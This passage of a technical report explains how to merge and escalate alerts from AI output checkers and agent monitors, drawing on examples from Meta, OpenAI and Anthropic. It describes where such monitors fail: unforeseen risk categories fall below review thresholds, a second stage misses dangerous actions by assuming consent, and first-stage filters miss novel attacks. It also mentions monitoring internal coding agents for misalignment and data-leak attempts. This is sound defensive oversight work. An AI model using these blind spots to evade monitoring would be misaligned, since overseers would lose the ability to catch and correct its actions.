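| Sum of points | All confidences added together | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Count of agreeing checkers | Number of confidences of at least 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy-OR | 1 minus the product of the chances that each flag is wrong | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

An operator can also train a model to combine the confidences, in which case the formula depends on the training data.

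### How averages dilute a grave flag

An average falls whenever the system adds a checker that finds nothing. This is reasonable if all the checkers test for the same fault, but when a personal-data detector finds nothing, that is no evidence that a dose is safe. If only E flagged the pharmacy reply, with a confidence of 0.7, and the other four checkers counted as zeros, the average would be 0.14.

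Nio, a small open-source tool that screens commands from AI agents, takes a weighted average of the scores from its five scoring steps. Nio's *How a final score becomes a verdict* gives two of the steps a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1. In a worked example, scores of 0.35, 0.42, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.60 produce a final score of 0.507. With the same weights, a pattern match at 0.9 and four scores of 0.1 would produce 0.21, and Nio would allow the command. If only the pattern match had run, its score of 0.9 would have blocked the command at the default setting.

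Nio limits the danger of dilution by skipping the average if any step reports a critical finding. It then blocks the command and records the maximum score of 1.0. In one example, the critical finding itself had scored 0.92. As a result, the final score doesn't distinguish a near-certain critical finding from a doubtful one.

If a merged alert takes the highest score from any checker, checkers that flag nothing can't lower the result, but a single unreliable checker can determine it. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) tested this rule on three safety classifiers, using the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the scores ranked unsafe texts above safe ones, where 1 is perfect. Averaged over six test sets, the rule reached 0.816, compared with 0.776 for the best single classifier. But on one difficult set it reached only 0.653, while Llama Guard alone reached 0.737.

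### Points and votes

A summed score rises with the number of flags, regardless of where they came from. Aguara, an open-source scanner that looks for security risks in files, gives each finding a risk score and a separate confidence. A critical finding starts with 40 points and a low-severity one with 8, and a multiplier raises the score for more dangerous categories. Each additional finding within five lines adds 5 points, up to a total of 100. A leaked credential rated critical scores 52 alone and 62 with two other findings nearby.

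With this formula, ten low-severity findings close together can score 53 points each, more than a critical leak on its own. Aguara also multiplies a finding's confidence by 1.1 if another finding is nearby. Two patterns that match the same password would therefore raise each other's risk score and confidence without adding any evidence. llmshieldr's rule for overlapping findings reduces this kind of double counting.

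Counting votes avoids the need for comparable scores. *CALM-AH* (2026), a system that detects ambivalence and hesitancy in videos, applies a separate threshold to each of its 15 classifiers to get a yes or no. It then takes a weighted vote, because probabilities from different types of classifier may not be comparable.

A majority vote only works among checkers that can all detect the problem. Only two of the pharmacy's five checkers look for personal data, so a majority vote of all five would ignore the disclosure. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a partial solution, used in a system for finding harmful German social media posts. The system's nine voters include specialists in the rarer categories, who never vote for the most common category. Their votes can change the result only when the other voters disagree.

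Agreement can also reflect a shared mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was correct for 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't identify which model to trust.

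The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so voting is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best. Using models from different companies may do little to prevent shared mistakes. When Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they gave the same answers, models in the same group were more alike in ability than in company. The study used legal questions rather than guardrail flags, but an operator should still check whether agreement between checkers predicts real problems before giving it much weight.

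### When noisy-OR double-counts

Noisy-OR gives the chance that at least one flag is right, assuming each flag is right or wrong independently of the others. If three flags each have a confidence of 0.4, each is more likely to be wrong than right, but the chance that all three are wrong is only 0.6³, or 0.216, so the combined confidence is 0.78.

If all three checkers reacted to the same misleading phrase, however, their flags count as one piece of evidence, and the confidence should stay at 0.4. As with false alarms, the chance that at least one flag is right lies between the highest individual value and the sum of the values, capped at 1.

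Agreement between checkers can also justify more confidence than noisy-OR gives. Suppose 2% of replies are faulty, and the three checkers err independently on both faulty and harmless replies. By Bayes' rule, each flag with a confidence of 0.4 multiplies the odds of a fault by about 33, so three such flags raise its probability to 99.9%. The same three flags can therefore justify a confidence of 0.4 or almost 1, depending on how the checkers' errors are related.

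Measurements of language models suggest that their errors overlap heavily. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is:

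k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For the nine models, this is about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same average accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Questions that were also hard for people explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's overall accuracy and that of independent judges.

With the same correlation, three checkers provide about 1.7 effective flags. Using 1.7 flags of 0.4 in noisy-OR, instead of three, gives a confidence of about 0.58. This discount is rough, and a better method is to calibrate the noisy-OR result against reviewers' decisions. If reviewers confirmed 140 of 200 past alerts with results near 0.92, the next such alert should show a confidence of 0.7.

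Noisy-OR makes more sense for flags A and B because the name and the phone number are separate items, and the reply discloses personal data if either flag is right. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, noisy-OR gives 0.98, although this still assumes that the detector's errors on the two items are independent.

### How Meta ranks posts for review

Meta has used a calibrated form of the highest-value rule on a very large scale to rank social media posts for human review (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022, *Bandits for Online Calibration*). Many risk models, from trained classifiers to simple text patterns, each score a post for one type of violation. The system divides each model's scores into ranges and learns a multiplier for each range from the severity that reviewers assigned to past posts. It then takes the highest adjusted score.

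Suppose a hate-speech model scores a post 0.9, and the multiplier for that range is 3, while a terrorism model scores it 0.5, with a multiplier of 8. The adjusted scores are 2.7 and 4. The post gets the higher score, 4, and the system can show that it came from the terrorism model.

Reviewers give harmless posts a severity of 0, so each adjusted score combines severity and confidence. A post with a 10% chance of having a severity of 10 gets the same score as one certain to have a severity of 1. This suits Meta's purpose of choosing which posts reviewers should see when they can't see them all. The ranking also depends on how many people are likely to view the post, which matters less for an assistant's private reply.

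The system learns only from posts that people review. If it always picked the posts it already rated worst, the reviews might never show that a new risk model was useful. It therefore raises a post's score when the estimate behind it is uncertain, so reviewers see some unfamiliar cases. It updates the multipliers every five minutes and gives older reviews less weight, because the content that breaks the rules keeps changing. A smaller operator could get similar information by sending reviewers a random sample of low-scoring alerts.

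In August 2021, Meta compared this system with its previous one, in which a single model ranked all types of violation. Reviewers handled about 964,000 posts under the new system and 1.18 million under the old one. For a fixed number of reviewers, the new system raised Meta's measure of the value of removing harmful content by 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 25.2%. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would need about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match the new one.

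The interval includes a very small benefit. The test also compared entire systems, so it can't separate the effect of taking the highest value from those of frequent recalibration and the search for unfamiliar cases. It supports recalibrating many specialised checkers more strongly than it supports choosing the highest value over noisy-OR.

Later research addresses both calibration and the use of reviewers' time. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) studies how to combine automatic decisions with human review when review capacity is limited. *MCGrad* (2025) presents a calibration method, used on hundreds of models at Meta, that aims to make scores accurate within particular groups of cases as well as on average. In live tests, it outperformed Platt scaling, an older method that fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, on 24 of 27 models. An operator with customers in several languages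 could have a similar need, since a checker may be calibrated overall but overconfident in one language.

### Rules between harm categories

A system can also use known relationships between categories of harm. *R²-Guard* starts with separate probabilities for categories such as self-harm and for the text being unsafe overall. It then applies weighted rules such as "self-harm instructions are a form of self-harm" and "self-harm is unsafe."

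Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for self-harm and 0.5 for unsafe overall, and the rule "self-harm implies unsafe" has a weight of 2. The method considers every combination of true and false, and multiplies the probability of each combination that obeys the rule by e², or about 7.4:

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Initial probability | Obeys the rule | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.35 | Yes | 2.59 |
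| Yes | No | 0.35 | No | 0.35 |
| No | Yes | 0.15 | Yes | 1.11 |
| No | No | 0.15 | Yes | 1.11 |

The two unsafe combinations account for 72% of the total, so the probability of unsafe content rises from 0.5 to 0.72. If the self-harm probability were 0, the probability of unsafe content would stay at 0.5.

This method averaged 0.869 on the six test sets, compared with 0.816 for the highest-value rule on the same three classifiers. Without the one set that Kang and Li built, the averages are 0.892 and 0.849, so the advantage doesn't depend on their own test. However, someone has to write the method's rules, and the tests measured whether it ranked texts correctly, not whether it gave merged alerts an accurate confidence.

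### Learning the combination from data

With enough reviewed alerts, an operator can train a model to combine the scores. Logistic regression, a common choice, learns a weight for each checker. *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a way to compare such methods for detecting fake videos. It first calibrates each detector, then fits the combination on training videos only, to keep the test fair. Combining the scores takes at most about two millionths of a second per video, far less than running the detectors, so a simpler rule would not save meaningful computing time.

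Hand-chosen weights can perform poorly. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, combined three signs that a conversation was becoming harmful. On artificial conversations, their weighted average had only about a 60% chance of ranking a harmful conversation above a harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. They therefore use a trained model as their main detector, which reached 92% on a separate test of human-written conversations. Because the tests differed, the two figures don't measure how much training improved the result.

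A trained model can't add information that the checkers lack. In Kohli's study, methods that gave more weight to accurate judges closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. R²-Guard had better results, possibly because related harm categories add information that repeated verdicts on the same question do not.

Training also takes many examples. Five checkers can produce 31 combinations of flags, so getting 20 reviewed alerts for each would take at least 620 reviews. Rare combinations would take much longer to collect, and any change to a checker could make the old examples misleading.

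### Choosing a rule

The best rule depends on the operator's goal. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, combined several safety classifiers for the benchmark in *AILuminate* (2025). It chose a rule that gave repeatable results and let as few unsafe replies as possible pass as safe. It keeps the exact rule secret so that developers can't tailor their models to it.

For merged alerts, these choices are reasonable starting points:

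| Purpose | Rule |
|---|---|
| Deciding which reviewer should get the alert | Highest severity |
| Estimating confidence with few reviewed alerts | Highest calibrated confidence |
| Estimating confidence with several hundred reviewed alerts | Noisy-OR or a learned model, calibrated on reviewers' decisions |
| Ordering a queue that is too long to finish | Severity times confidence, with both shown separately |
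| Combining yes-or-no checkers for the same harm | Number of agreeing checkers, with the measured precision for each number |
| Combining repeated runs of one inconsistent checker | Average |

A pharmacy that has just introduced its checkers has few reviewed alerts, so it should send the dose alert to someone qualified to handle a critical case and show a confidence of 0.3 for "critical" and 0.7 for "high or above". The 0.7 may be too low if the checkers' errors are largely independent, but the alert will still reach the right reviewer because its severity determines where it goes.

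## When should a merged alert be escalated to a person?

An operator should send a merged alert to a person when a missed problem would cost more, on average, than a review. A few grave categories should reach a person regardless of that sum. Everything else can have a cheaper outcome:

| Outcome | What the system does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Stores the alert without notifying anyone | Low severity, or software has already removed the harm |
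| Automatic block | Withholds or masks the text | High confidence, and a wrong block would do little damage |
| Second automatic check | Sends the reply to a slower, more accurate checker | Middling confidence, or checkers disagree |
| Routine review | Puts the alert in a person's queue | Serious harm that can wait some hours |
| Urgent review | Pages the person responsible | Critical severity, and harm that may be under way or hard to undo |

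One alert can have two outcomes. The system might block a reply immediately and also put the alert in the routine queue, so a person can later decide whether the block was right.

Urgent review needs a default action in case nobody decides in time. OpenAI has one for training and testing its most capable models. If its monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. A pharmacy could likewise keep a doubtful reply blocked until a pharmacist releases it.

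### Grounds for choosing an outcome

The decision to escalate a merged alert usually depends first on its severity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes an automatic monitor that grades the behaviour of the company's internal coding agents from 0 to 4, with people mainly reviewing grades 3 and 4. Such a cut-off can limit how many alerts people have to review. IT Brief UK, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many from the company's own deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level.

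But a severity cut-off can miss unfamiliar problems. To simulate an unforeseen problem, OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions and reran the monitor. Of the cases originally graded 3, 95% still got at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3. Most would therefore have fallen below the usual threshold for human review. OpenAI is developing extra stages that pick out unusual cases graded 1 or 2. A smaller operator could do something similar by escalating flags that match no category in its table.

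When confidence is high, the system can often act without a person, for example by masking a phone number. If a checker is only 30% confident that a reply sounds rude, a log entry is enough, but the system should escalate a 30% chance of a dangerous dose to a person.

Disagreement between checkers is a reason to review an alert again. *HydroJEV* (2026), a system that screens water networks for cyberattacks and faults, accepts a harmless verdict only if two checkers agree on it. Otherwise, a stronger language model decides. If the first checker fails to run, the case always goes to the stronger model. The rule is deliberately stricter about harmless verdicts because the worst mistake is to dismiss a real attack or fault. In a guardrail, this rule should apply only to checkers that test for the same harm.

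An alert about harm that is easy to undo can wait. Anthropic grades sessions of its programming agent, Claude Code, on a scale that accounts for how reversible the harm is. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the scale, on which 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company.

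Escalation may also come too late. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the request doesn't undo the action. The same applies to a chat reply the customer has already read.

The category determines who should get the alert. OpenAI's moderate-severity alerts went to its teams for safety oversight and security incidents. In a pharmacy, a privacy officer can judge a disclosure but not a dose. If a merged alert has flags from two categories with different owners, the owner of the more serious category should get it and be able to bring in the other owner.

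### Categories that always reach a person

For some categories, such as self-harm instructions, a person should review every alert, however low its confidence score. These problems are rare, so the operator has little data on how often the checkers are right. If reviewers have rejected all of the last 50 self-harm alerts, real cases could still make up about 6% of such alerts. The right response may also be something only a person can do, such as phoning the customer.

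Claude Code has a related safeguard called "hard deny" for actions such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve these actions, so a user who wants one has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

If any flag in a merged alert belongs to one of these categories, the whole alert should go to a person, but the list of categories should stay short. If a category has a precision of 2% and produces 200 alerts a day, reviewers will rightly dismiss 196 of them and may start to dismiss the other four.

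### When a later flag reopens an alert

Merging software can attach a new flag to an existing alert without notifying anyone, since the reviewer already knows about the problem. This is dangerous if the new flag is more serious than the ones the reviewer saw.

Suppose a reviewer closes the pharmacy's dose alert after correcting the assistant's instructions. The next day, the customer writes that they have been taking 8 g a day, and a checker flags a medical emergency. Both alerts come from the same wrong dose, but the reviewer's decision doesn't cover the emergency.

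When a reviewer closes a merged alert, the program should store the severity, categories and confidence that the reviewer saw. It should reopen the alert if a new flag raises the severity, adds a category that always goes to a person, or raises the confidence enough to change the outcome. The reopened alert should show what has changed, or the reviewer may mistake it for a repeat and close it again.

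The number of repeats can also justify escalation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that normally returns a blocked action to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the user, or ends the session if no user is available. A pharmacy could count how often the same wrong dose appears across conversations, because if ten customers get the same bad advice, a source document is probably wrong.

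### Routing the pharmacy's two alerts

The disclosure alert (flags A, B and C) and the dose alert (D, E and F) should go to different people, and the urgency depends on whether the customer has seen the reply:

| Alert | Reply still held back | Reply already sent |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Mask the name and number, then log | Routine review by the privacy officer |
| Dose | Keep the reply blocked, with routine review by a pharmacist | Urgent review by a pharmacist who can contact the customer |

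The dose alert reaches a person in both cases because flag F concerns self-harm, even though its confidence for "critical" is 0.3. Once someone else has read Jane Doe's number, masking it no longer helps, and the privacy officer has to decide whether to tell her.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the confidence that an alert concerns a real problem, L the cost of missing that problem, and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected cost is pL. If the reviewer always judges correctly, the operator should escalate when:

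pL > c

The lowest confidence that justifies a review is therefore c/L. If reviewers catch only a share r of real problems, a review prevents an average loss of prL, and the minimum confidence rises to c/(rL). L should include only the harm that remains after any automatic action. For example, a missed phone number does much less harm if software has already masked it.

Limited time raises the threshold. Suppose a review costs 5, in any currency, and an operator receives these alerts each day:

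| Type of alert | Alerts per day | Confidence | Cost of a miss | Expected cost without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose | 10 | 0.3 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Disclosed health information | 30 | 0.5 | 400 | 200 |
| Disclosed phone number | 80 | 0.8 | 50 | 40 |
| Rude tone | 200 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 |

All 320 alerts pass the test, because even a rude reply has an expected loss above 5. But if the staff can review only 60 alerts a day, they should review all the dose and health alerts and 20 of the phone number alerts. Reviewing any other alert would mean skipping one of those phone number alerts, whose review prevents an expected loss of 40, so the threshold for escalation rises from 5 to 40.

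At that price, a phone number alert needs a confidence of 80%, up from 10%. A dose alert needs only 0.4%, up from 0.05%, so in practice the shortage affects only the milder categories. The gap between 40 and 5 is also a reason to add a second reviewer. If some alerts take longer to review than others, the operator should rank them by expected loss prevented per minute.

A small change in a checker can use up the time reviewers have. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) simulates a data-sharing system in which people approve some of the drafts that participants submit. Switching classifier versions raised the share of test drafts that needed human review from 36.8% to 71.1%. With the second version and the lowest submission rate, three approvers kept up with 200 participants but not with 500.

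### When more oversight lets more danger through

The cost rule assumes that reviewers are equally reliable all day. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires, using 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan chose many hard cases and labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest.

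The labels themselves are open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. This measure works for three or more reviewers:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average share of reviewer pairs that give an action the same label, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. The three roles therefore achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. They differed mostly in how much risk they accepted. The pragmatic role labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious role labeled 45 safe. The majority verdict matched Turan's label for 74% of the actions.

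Turan assigned a cost to each decision:

| Turan's label | Cost of allowing the action | Cost of escalating it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Block | 50 | 1 |

If an action is either safe or should be blocked, these costs justify a review once the chance that it should be blocked exceeds 2%. If it is either safe or needs approval, the threshold is about 17%. The scores did not separate safe and dangerous actions well enough for such low thresholds, and the lowest-cost policy was to escalate almost everything. Turan acknowledges that this result depends on the chosen cost of 50.

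That result assumes a tireless reviewer. In the fatigue simulation, the chance of a correct judgement after ℓ reviews is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before accuracy starts to fall. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 100% reliable up to the 25th review, 60% reliable at the 45th and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards. In the table, an action counts as dangerous unless Turan had labelled it safe.

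| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse in all three cases. But even with a capacity of 10, the best escalation rate meant 80 reviews, because an exhausted reviewer in this model still catches one in five dangerous actions, and nobody reviews the actions that the guard allows.

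The formula also implies that an extra review harms only the reviews after it. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer who saw all 83 dangerous actions first would let about 37% of them through even if everything were escalated, which is better than the 42% at Turan's best rate. No real checker sorts a queue perfectly, but an operator should put the most serious alerts first before deciding which to drop.

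Turan assumed the fatigue and its numerical values, and tested no human reviewers. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers after a break. In Anthropic's tests, paid programmers caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, which supports the direction of the effect but not Turan's formula. The simulation is therefore a good reason to measure reviewers' accuracy at different workloads, but it is weak support for setting an escalation rate of 64%. Deliberately overloading reviewers is also a recognised danger.

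### A second automatic check before the reviewer

A second check can shorten the queue, depending on which cases it examines. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes two arrangements. In confirmation, the second check examines what the first flagged, and an alert needs both flags. In screening, it examines what the first passed, and either flag is enough. For two independent checks, each with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the results are:

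| Arrangement | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 81% | 0.25% |
| Screening | 99% | 9.75% |

An operator with too many alerts wants confirmation, which costs some recall. Claude Code uses it to decide whether an agent's action may proceed. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reads the case again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic measured both stages:

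| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let more of the dangerous actions through. There were only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

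The cost rule can show whether adding the second stage is worthwhile. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous and a person reviews every flag. Adding the second stage cuts the number of alerts from about 858 to about 48, but misses roughly one more dangerous action. This is worthwhile if a miss does less harm than about 780 extra reviews. A dangerous dose might do more harm than that. On the other hand, someone who reads 858 alerts may well miss more than one dangerous action through fatigue.

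*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger reduction for a system that protects Claude against requests for help with weapons, such as biological ones. The system ran on real traffic for a month without affecting users. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the first stage, a test of the model's internal signals that needs very little compute, passed about 5,500 to the second stage, and the system would have refused 50. These counts don't show how many of the other 5,450 were harmful.

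A second stage that confirms alerts can't catch anything the first stage fails to pass on. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this with attacks on websites. A fast model called Jev escalated 99% of one type of attack that was missing from its training data. When Jev saw only the 20% of traffic chosen by a filter that needed less compute, the combined system escalated just 19% of those attacks with one filter and 79% with another. Operators should therefore test the first stage on kinds of harm it was not built to detect.

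A system can recheck only the doubtful flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, sets two thresholds on the first checker's score and uses a more compute-intensive language model to decide the cases in between. A wider band catches more errors but takes more compute. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) shows why the band's width should depend on the checker. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 sends scores from 0.10 to 0.20 to the next stage, while a margin of 0.15 sends scores from 0 to 0.30, which may be most of the traffic.

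This method needs meaningful scores, but some checkers return only a verdict. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) used separate models to estimate whether a guardrail's verdict was correct, given only the text and the verdict. They tested three guardrails on 13 datasets, each time holding one dataset out of training. The guardrails were wrong in 33% to 44% of cases. By accepting only the verdicts rated most likely to be correct, an operator could keep 24% to 36% of all verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%, or 38% to 52% with an error rate of 15%.

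At the upper end of that range, the operator would accept 5,200 of 10,000 verdicts, about 780 (15%) of them wrong, and pass the other 4,800 to a stronger automatic check. Faulkner and colleagues propose such a check but did not test one, so the figures don't show how many errors it would correct. A 15% error rate would also be far too high for medical doses.

The method may even lengthen the reviewer's queue. The three guardrails missed 46% to 59% of harmful texts on average and wrongly flagged only 6% to 10% of harmless ones. Many of the doubtful verdicts are therefore probably misses, and rechecking them would produce new alerts.

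The estimates are also better for ranking verdicts than for calculation. Even the best-calibrated model had a calibration error of about 21% on unfamiliar data. That is too large for an operator to use the estimate as p in the cost rule, but the operator can sort verdicts by it and set the cut-off from the error rate in a sample that people have reviewed.

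## Does merging alerts reduce the reviewers' workload?

Merging overlapping flags shortens the queue, but it saves reviewers little time if they could have dismissed each repeat in a few seconds. Evidence from security teams, cloud operators and hospitals suggests that people can respond better to a shorter queue. However, most of this evidence comes from removing or grading alerts rather than merging them, and little of it includes the time people spent on alerts.

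### Alerts, minutes and correct decisions

Many studies report workload as a number of alerts, because software can count alerts without observing anyone at work. An operator who pays reviewers by the hour cares more about how long the reviews take. The customers' safety depends on how many correct decisions the reviewers make in that time.

Alerts and minutes can diverge because a merged alert takes longer to read than an ordinary one. Suppose m flags concern one problem. A reviewer needs t seconds for the first alert, r seconds for each repeat that arrives as a separate alert, and u seconds for each extra flag inside a merged alert. Separate alerts take t + (m − 1)r seconds and a merged alert takes t + (m − 1)u, so merging saves:

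(m − 1)(r − u)

Merging therefore saves time only if a repeat takes longer as a separate alert than as an extra entry in a merged one. For the three flags about the paracetamol dose, suppose t is 60 seconds and u is 10:

| Who would get the repeats | Time per repeat | Three separate alerts | One merged alert | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different reviewers | 60 s | 180 s | 80 s | 56% |
| The same reviewer, later in the day | 25 s | 110 s | 80 s | 27% |
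| The same reviewer, one after another | 8 s | 76 s | 80 s | −5% |

The number of alerts falls by 67% in every row. The bottom row also shows that an operator can get most of the benefit without merging alerts, by sending all alerts about one reply to the same person, one after another.

The saving is even smaller across a whole queue, because most alerts may have only one flag. In the earlier example of 10,000 replies with independent false positives, merging cut the queue from 1,390 alerts to 1,051, or by 24%. With the timings above, merging would cut review time by 20% if the repeats would otherwise go to different reviewers, and by 7% if they would reach the same reviewer later in the day. If the same reviewer would otherwise see them one after another, merging would increase review time by 1%.

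Merging can also make reviewers more accurate, because the extra information may help them, or less accurate, because they may overlook a detail in the longer text. Suppose they judge 90% of problems correctly with separate alerts and 85% with merged ones. At 180 seconds per problem, a reviewer with separate alerts judges 18 of 20 problems correctly in an hour. At 80 seconds per problem, a reviewer with merged alerts judges about 38 of 45 correctly. Merging is clearly better if 100 problems are waiting and the reviewer has one hour. If only ten are waiting, the reviewer finishes either way, and merging just adds mistakes.

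*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for AI tools that assist security analysts. It divides the time an investigation takes by hand by the time it takes with the tool, including waiting for the model, verifying its output, switching and doing the remaining work. A result above 1 means the tool saves time. Suppose three alerts would take 180 seconds to review separately. If they are merged into one alert with a machine-written summary, and the reviewer spends 10 seconds waiting for the summary, 50 verifying it, 10 switching and 60 deciding, the total is 130 seconds and the result is about 1.4. If the reviewer distrusted the summary and spent 120 seconds verifying it against the original flags, the result would drop below 1.

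They also calculate fatigue as accuracy at the start of a shift minus accuracy at a later time. A reviewer who is right 92% of the time in the first hour and 80% in the sixth has lost 12 percentage points. If merging relieves fatigue, that loss should shrink. Turan's simulation can't test this, because its reviewer tires with each review regardless of how long the review takes.

### Evidence from security teams

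Ndichu and colleagues reviewed research from 2015 to 2026 on using AI to filter, rank, group and explain security alerts. They kept 119 publications and treated 87 as core studies. Only nine of the 87 include evidence from real operations, and none of the nine is mainly about grouping alerts. Of the 30 studies that are, 29 used public benchmarks or simulated attacks, and one had weaker evidence. Many of the grouping studies use graph neural networks, which learn from networks of linked items, but only a minority of those studies report processing delays, memory use or savings in analysts' time under realistic loads.

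The field study closest to merging is DeepCASE, which the survey classes as filtering. It summarises the events that led up to a security event and clusters similar sequences, so analysts can label whole clusters instead of single events. DeepCASE reduced analysts' workload by 90.53%, and its reported rate of underestimating risk was below 0.001%.

If that figure refers to the number of items, the time saved depends on how long a cluster takes to label. The saving is about 72% if a cluster takes three times as long as a single event, and about 5% if it takes ten times as long. Merging the flags on one reply is unlikely to save as much as DeepCASE does, because each decision covers only that reply, while a DeepCASE label applies to many occurrences of the same pattern.

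A randomised trial of Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security analysts, measured the performance of 149 novice analysts. Those with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 7% more accurate, with a gain of 46.2% on summarising an incident. This suggests that a good summary could make a merged alert quicker to read, although the trial did not test merging. Microsoft evaluated its own product, the participants were not blinded, and nobody has independently replicated the results.

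Published results probably overstate how well such tools work. Ndichu and colleagues found very few well-documented negative results, and they advise treating the reported figures as upper bounds. Members of their own team co-wrote four of the nine field studies, but field evidence on grouping is scarce whether or not those four are counted.

### Removing noise in cloud systems

The largest reductions often come from removing alerts rather than merging them. *AlertGuardian* describes a system at a large internet company that creates an artificial alert every minute and learns which real alerts tend to occur with it. An alert that keeps appearing whether or not anything is wrong will resemble the artificial one, so the system removes it. In tests on gaming, office, media and education services, this removed 93.8% to 95.5% of alerts.

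Two of the tested methods were closer to merging. One clustered the alerts and kept only a central example from each cluster, which removed 89% to 91% of alerts. The other suppressed an alert if a similar one had appeared within the past minute, which removed 87% or 88%. Both lost some critical alerts, but both discarded the alerts they grouped. Merging would not require this if each merged alert kept its source record.

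In the gaming service, alerts fell from 300,000 a day to about 15,000. That is still about ten a minute, and reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 125 hours of work a day. An operator can therefore learn little about workload from the 95% reduction without also knowing how many alerts the staff can handle.

The system's next step does merge alerts. A language model reads the alerts that remain from each minute and decides whether anyone needs to act. If so, it writes one report with up to five relevant alerts, a probable cause and a remedy. The average time to recover from a failure in the gaming service fell from 156 minutes to 21.

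This is a large practical improvement, but merging may not account for all of it. The comparison had no control group, and the company also removed some alerts and improved its alert rules in the same service. Recovery time measures how soon the service worked again, which can improve even if people do the same amount of work.

The system also proposes changes to the rules that create alerts. Before engineers see a proposal, the system tests the new rule on past alerts and requires it to keep every critical one. Across the four services, engineers accepted 158 of 194 proposals (81%) to merge duplicate rules, but only 111 of 385 proposals (29%) to combine similar rules into a broader one, which risked overgeneralising. Operators of output checkers can expect a similar difference. Reviewers may readily accept one alert for two flags on the same phone number, but object to one alert for everything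 that concerns privacy.

### Fixing the cause

Merging can save more work if it leads someone to the cause of the alerts. In *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency*, Julisch studied intrusion detection systems that triggered thousands of alarms a day. He argued that operators should find and fix the root causes, and used clustering to help find them. Most of the saving comes from alarms that no longer occur once someone fixes their cause.

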